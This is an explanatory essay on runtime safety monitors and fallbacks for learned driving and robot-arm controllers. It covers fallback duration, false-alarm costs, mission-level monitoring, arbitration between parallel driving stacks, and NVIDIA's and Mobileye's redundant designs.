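An aircraft cannot stop in flight. If it is half an hour from a runway, the fallback has to fly it for half an hour and then land it. If the fallback fails once in 100,000 hours, that half hour adds a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ to each handover. To keep catastrophic failures below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the monitor may hand over at most once every 5,000 hours, including false alarms. The example car's fallback has to work for only about 3.5 seconds, so at the same failure rate it adds about 10⁻⁸ per stop.

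A pilot can take over in many aircraft, so regulators have started with functions that advise a crew. Engineers can also use a simpler flight controller as the fallback, as on the Boeing 777. Both are good fallbacks, but they require a pilot or controller that can fly the whole aircraft safely, which is much harder to provide than a fallback that applies full braking.

A monitor can also act too late for the system to reach a safe state. Engineers can measure this in simulation by going back to the moment of the alarm and trying the fallback. *Dual Stress* (2026) did this for a monitor on a simulated vehicle and found that full braking from the alarm onwards avoided 82 of 85 collisions. The study had not yet tested the same braking at moments without an alarm, so the result doesn't show how much the timing of the alarm contributed.

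Whether the system is protected also depends on the fallback. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) restarted a simulated robot arm's failed attempts from many points along the way. They counted a point as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%. Of 66 failures, 14 contained such a point when the robot's learned controller carried on, and 34 did when the robot could also pause, put down what it was holding and pull back before continuing. In some other conditions, the same manoeuvre made recovery less likely.

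### Hazards without a formula

Engineers can write a collision as a formula because it is a relation between positions. They can't do the same for obeying a police officer's gesture, which may direct the car through a red light or back from a closed bridge. To check the network's response, a monitor would have to work out the instruction from camera images. In practice, that takes another learned component with the same weakness as the one it checks.

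Engineers can still limit the damage. If the officer steps into the lane, the collision monitor stops the car. The carmaker can also keep the car away from places where officers direct traffic, or have it call a remote operator when it detects an officer, though calling an operator this way requires software that recognises officers.

A monitor can check for some hazards other than collisions if it is given the rules as data. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car a list of checkpoints, some restricted areas and a fuel budget. They injected faulty commands that were safe at the time but made the car skip a checkpoint, enter a restricted area or run out of budget. Their monitor predicts several steps ahead and rejects a command if it would leave the car unable to complete its mission.

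| Monitor | Missions completed | Runs with a detected mission fault | Runs that entered a restricted area |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Simplex monitor for driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% |
| Mission rules, current state only | 44% | 41% | 29% |
| Mission rules, several steps ahead | 73% | 59% | 15% |

Each row covers 108 runs. The Simplex monitor made no difference because it had no rule for any of these faults. The monitor in the third row detected many of them but acted too late. In a smaller test with a learned network issuing the commands, the car completed 28% of its missions without a monitor and 75% with the new one.

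The car with the new monitor still failed in 30 runs. The fallback, which slows the car and keeps it in its lane, had taken over in all 30, and in 24 the car broke a driving-safety limit. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback was too weak. These failures illustrate why a Simplex proof requires a verified fallback. In runs without injected faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of feasible commands, depending on how far ahead it looked. These figures vary erratically and seem to come from about six runs each, so I wouldn't use them to choose a look-ahead setting.

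### The cost of unneeded interventions

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Learned driving models can run at this rate; *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests monitors for one that produces ten plans a second. If one decision in 100,000 is a false alarm, the car intervenes unnecessarily about every 2.8 hours. A thousand cars each driving two hours a day would make about 720 unnecessary emergency stops daily.

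These stops can injure people. If another car is following 20 m behind at the same speed, and its driver reacts after 1.5 s and brakes equally hard, it hits the car in front at a relative speed of 9 m/s (32 km/h).

Real emergencies are far rarer than false alarms. Suppose the car meets a blocked lane once every 50 hours and the network misses one obstacle in 10,000. The car then needs the monitor once in 500,000 hours, during which the monitor raises 180,000 false alarms. If one unneeded stop in 10,000 caused a crash as bad as hitting the obstacle, the monitor would cause 18 such crashes for each one it prevented. It would prevent more crashes than it caused only if it raised fewer than one false alarm in about 1.8 million decisions.

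Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate a similar break-even point for robot arms. If p is the share of attempts that fail, S is the average saving from stopping a failing attempt early, and C is the cost of stopping a good one, then the monitor is worth using only if its false-alarm rate is below

f = p/(1 − p) × S/C

Even a detector that recognised every failure immediately would be worth using only if it stopped no more than 2.0% to 3.3% of the successful attempts. One real monitor, set to a 5% false-alarm rate, did worse than having no monitor. The real monitors would have passed on the usual measures of detection quality in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of them beat never intervening in any of 15 cost comparisons. The result doesn't carry over directly to cars, because stopping a robot arm saves only time, while stopping a car can save a life. But failures are also much rarer in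 cars, which makes p tiny.

The car's numbers probably overstate the problem. A cloud of steam that looks like an obstacle for one second produces ten false alarms but only one stop. If false alarms usually came in groups like this, the average time between false stops would be about 28 hours instead of 2.8. A monitor can also start with a mild response, such as releasing the throttle, and brake hard only if the obstacle is still there.

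Developers can also loosen the monitor, for example by requiring several alarms in a row before it acts. If the car's monitor waits for three, the car brakes 0.2 s later. The proof then holds only if the threshold at 20 m/s rises from 40.4 m to 46.7 m. The higher threshold makes the monitor intervene earlier, which may bring back some of the unneeded stops. If the threshold stays at 40.4 m, the car can hit the lorry at about 8.7 m/s.

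*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows a simulated example in which an uncertainty monitor needed three consecutive warnings. It gave fewer than three in a row, and the car hit a pedestrian. The example comes from the developers of a competing monitor, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed the pedestrian whose classification kept changing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software held back hard braking for one second after recognising a hazard, because the developers were worried about false alarms. At 20 m/s, a car travels 20 m in that second, more than half of the 37.3 m that the example car needs to stop.

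### Which stack gets the last word

Some carmakers run two complete driving systems, or stacks, in parallel. One is usually an end-to-end network and the other has separate modules for perception and planning. An arbiter chooses between their plans. In a Simplex design the monitor has a veto, but an arbiter can also score the plans and choose the higher one. The difference matters when the two stacks disagree about whether there is a lorry:

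| Situation | The modular stack has a veto | The higher score wins |
|---|---|---|
| Only the modular stack detects the lorry | The car stops | The car may drive on |
| Only the network detects the lorry | The network brakes | The network probably brakes |
| Neither detects the lorry | The car hits it | The car hits it |
| There is no lorry, but the modular stack reports one | Unneeded stop | The car may drive on |

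*AutoAgent0* also gives an example of the first row. When animals crossed the road in front of a simulated car, a rule-based safety monitor issued a braking command. The network's plan scored higher, so the car drove on, and later braking came too late to prevent collisions. Scoring is another way to loosen a monitor. It avoids some unnecessary stops but loses the guarantee.

### NVIDIA's two stacks

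NVIDIA's driving software, which Mercedes-Benz uses in its CLA model, pairs an end-to-end network with what the company calls a safety-certified "parallel classical safety stack". In a separate NVIDIA announcement, Marco Pavone, its lead researcher on automated driving, said that end-to-end systems "preclude traditional compositional design and verification", which explains why the company wants the second stack.

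NVIDIA cites several outside assessments in support of its safety claims:

| Evidence that NVIDIA cites | Assessor | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Best Performer of 2025, among 49 models tested | Euro NCAP | The whole CLA, including crash protection and driver assistance |
| Assessment against UN requirements for complex electronic systems | TÜV Rheinland | The driving software |
| Cybersecurity certificate | TÜV SÜD | Development processes |
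| Conformity with ASIL D | Not named in the announcement | The operating system |

The Euro NCAP result is good independent evidence that the car's active safety functions work in standard tests. But none of these assessments, as NVIDIA describes them, shows how often the classical stack overrides the network, whether it has a veto, or how often both stacks miss the same obstacle. The ASIL D result covers the software that both stacks run on, which helps protect against software crashes but doesn't improve either stack's detection of lorries.

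The classical stack's perception is probably learned, at least in part. NVIDIA calls the stack a "perception and planning stack" without explaining how the perception works, but in its safety report it says that the older, modular approach to automated driving refined perception with multiple deep neural networks. Text about its safety software on SelfDrivingCars360 describes the guardrails as deterministic and rule-based but includes "world model perception" in the same layer. "Classical" may therefore mean modular, with hand-written rules that act on a learned list of objects. Such rules can catch a bad plan around a lorry only if the lorry is on the list.

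NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes the checks on its driving model as independent. Two separately trained perception systems can protect each other, even if both are learned, as long as they rarely miss the same obstacle. Showing this requires measuring how often they fail together, and a small shared cause can produce more joint misses than all their independent failures. The same question applies to Waymo's validation layer, which the company calls independent although the main model supplies some of its signals. The CLA also has a driver, who must supervise the system and is the last fallback.

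### Mobileye's third component

In Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback proposal, the primary and the fallback each propose what the car should do, and the guardian decides whether the primary's proposal is acceptable. If it isn't, the car follows the fallback. Majority voting gives no result when three systems propose steering left, steering right and going straight, but a guardian can still accept or reject the primary's proposal.

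The design fails only if at least two of its three components (the primary, the guardian and the fallback) are wrong. If the guardian rejects the primary, rightly or wrongly, the car is still safe as long as the fallback is right. If each component is wrong once in 10,000 encounters and their errors are independent, the car fails about three times in 100 million encounters. This estimate is derived from the design, and the actual rate depends on how often the components fail together in real driving.

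The proposal also offers the best solution to the false-alarm problem. In the example car, a false alarm causes an emergency stop. With a fallback that can drive normally, a false alarm only switches control to the fallback, so the guardian can be strict.

A fallback that capable is far more complex than full braking and probably contains learned perception of its own, so engineers can't prove that it will always recover. They have to measure its failures instead, and they again need millions of test encounters to show that two components rarely fail together.
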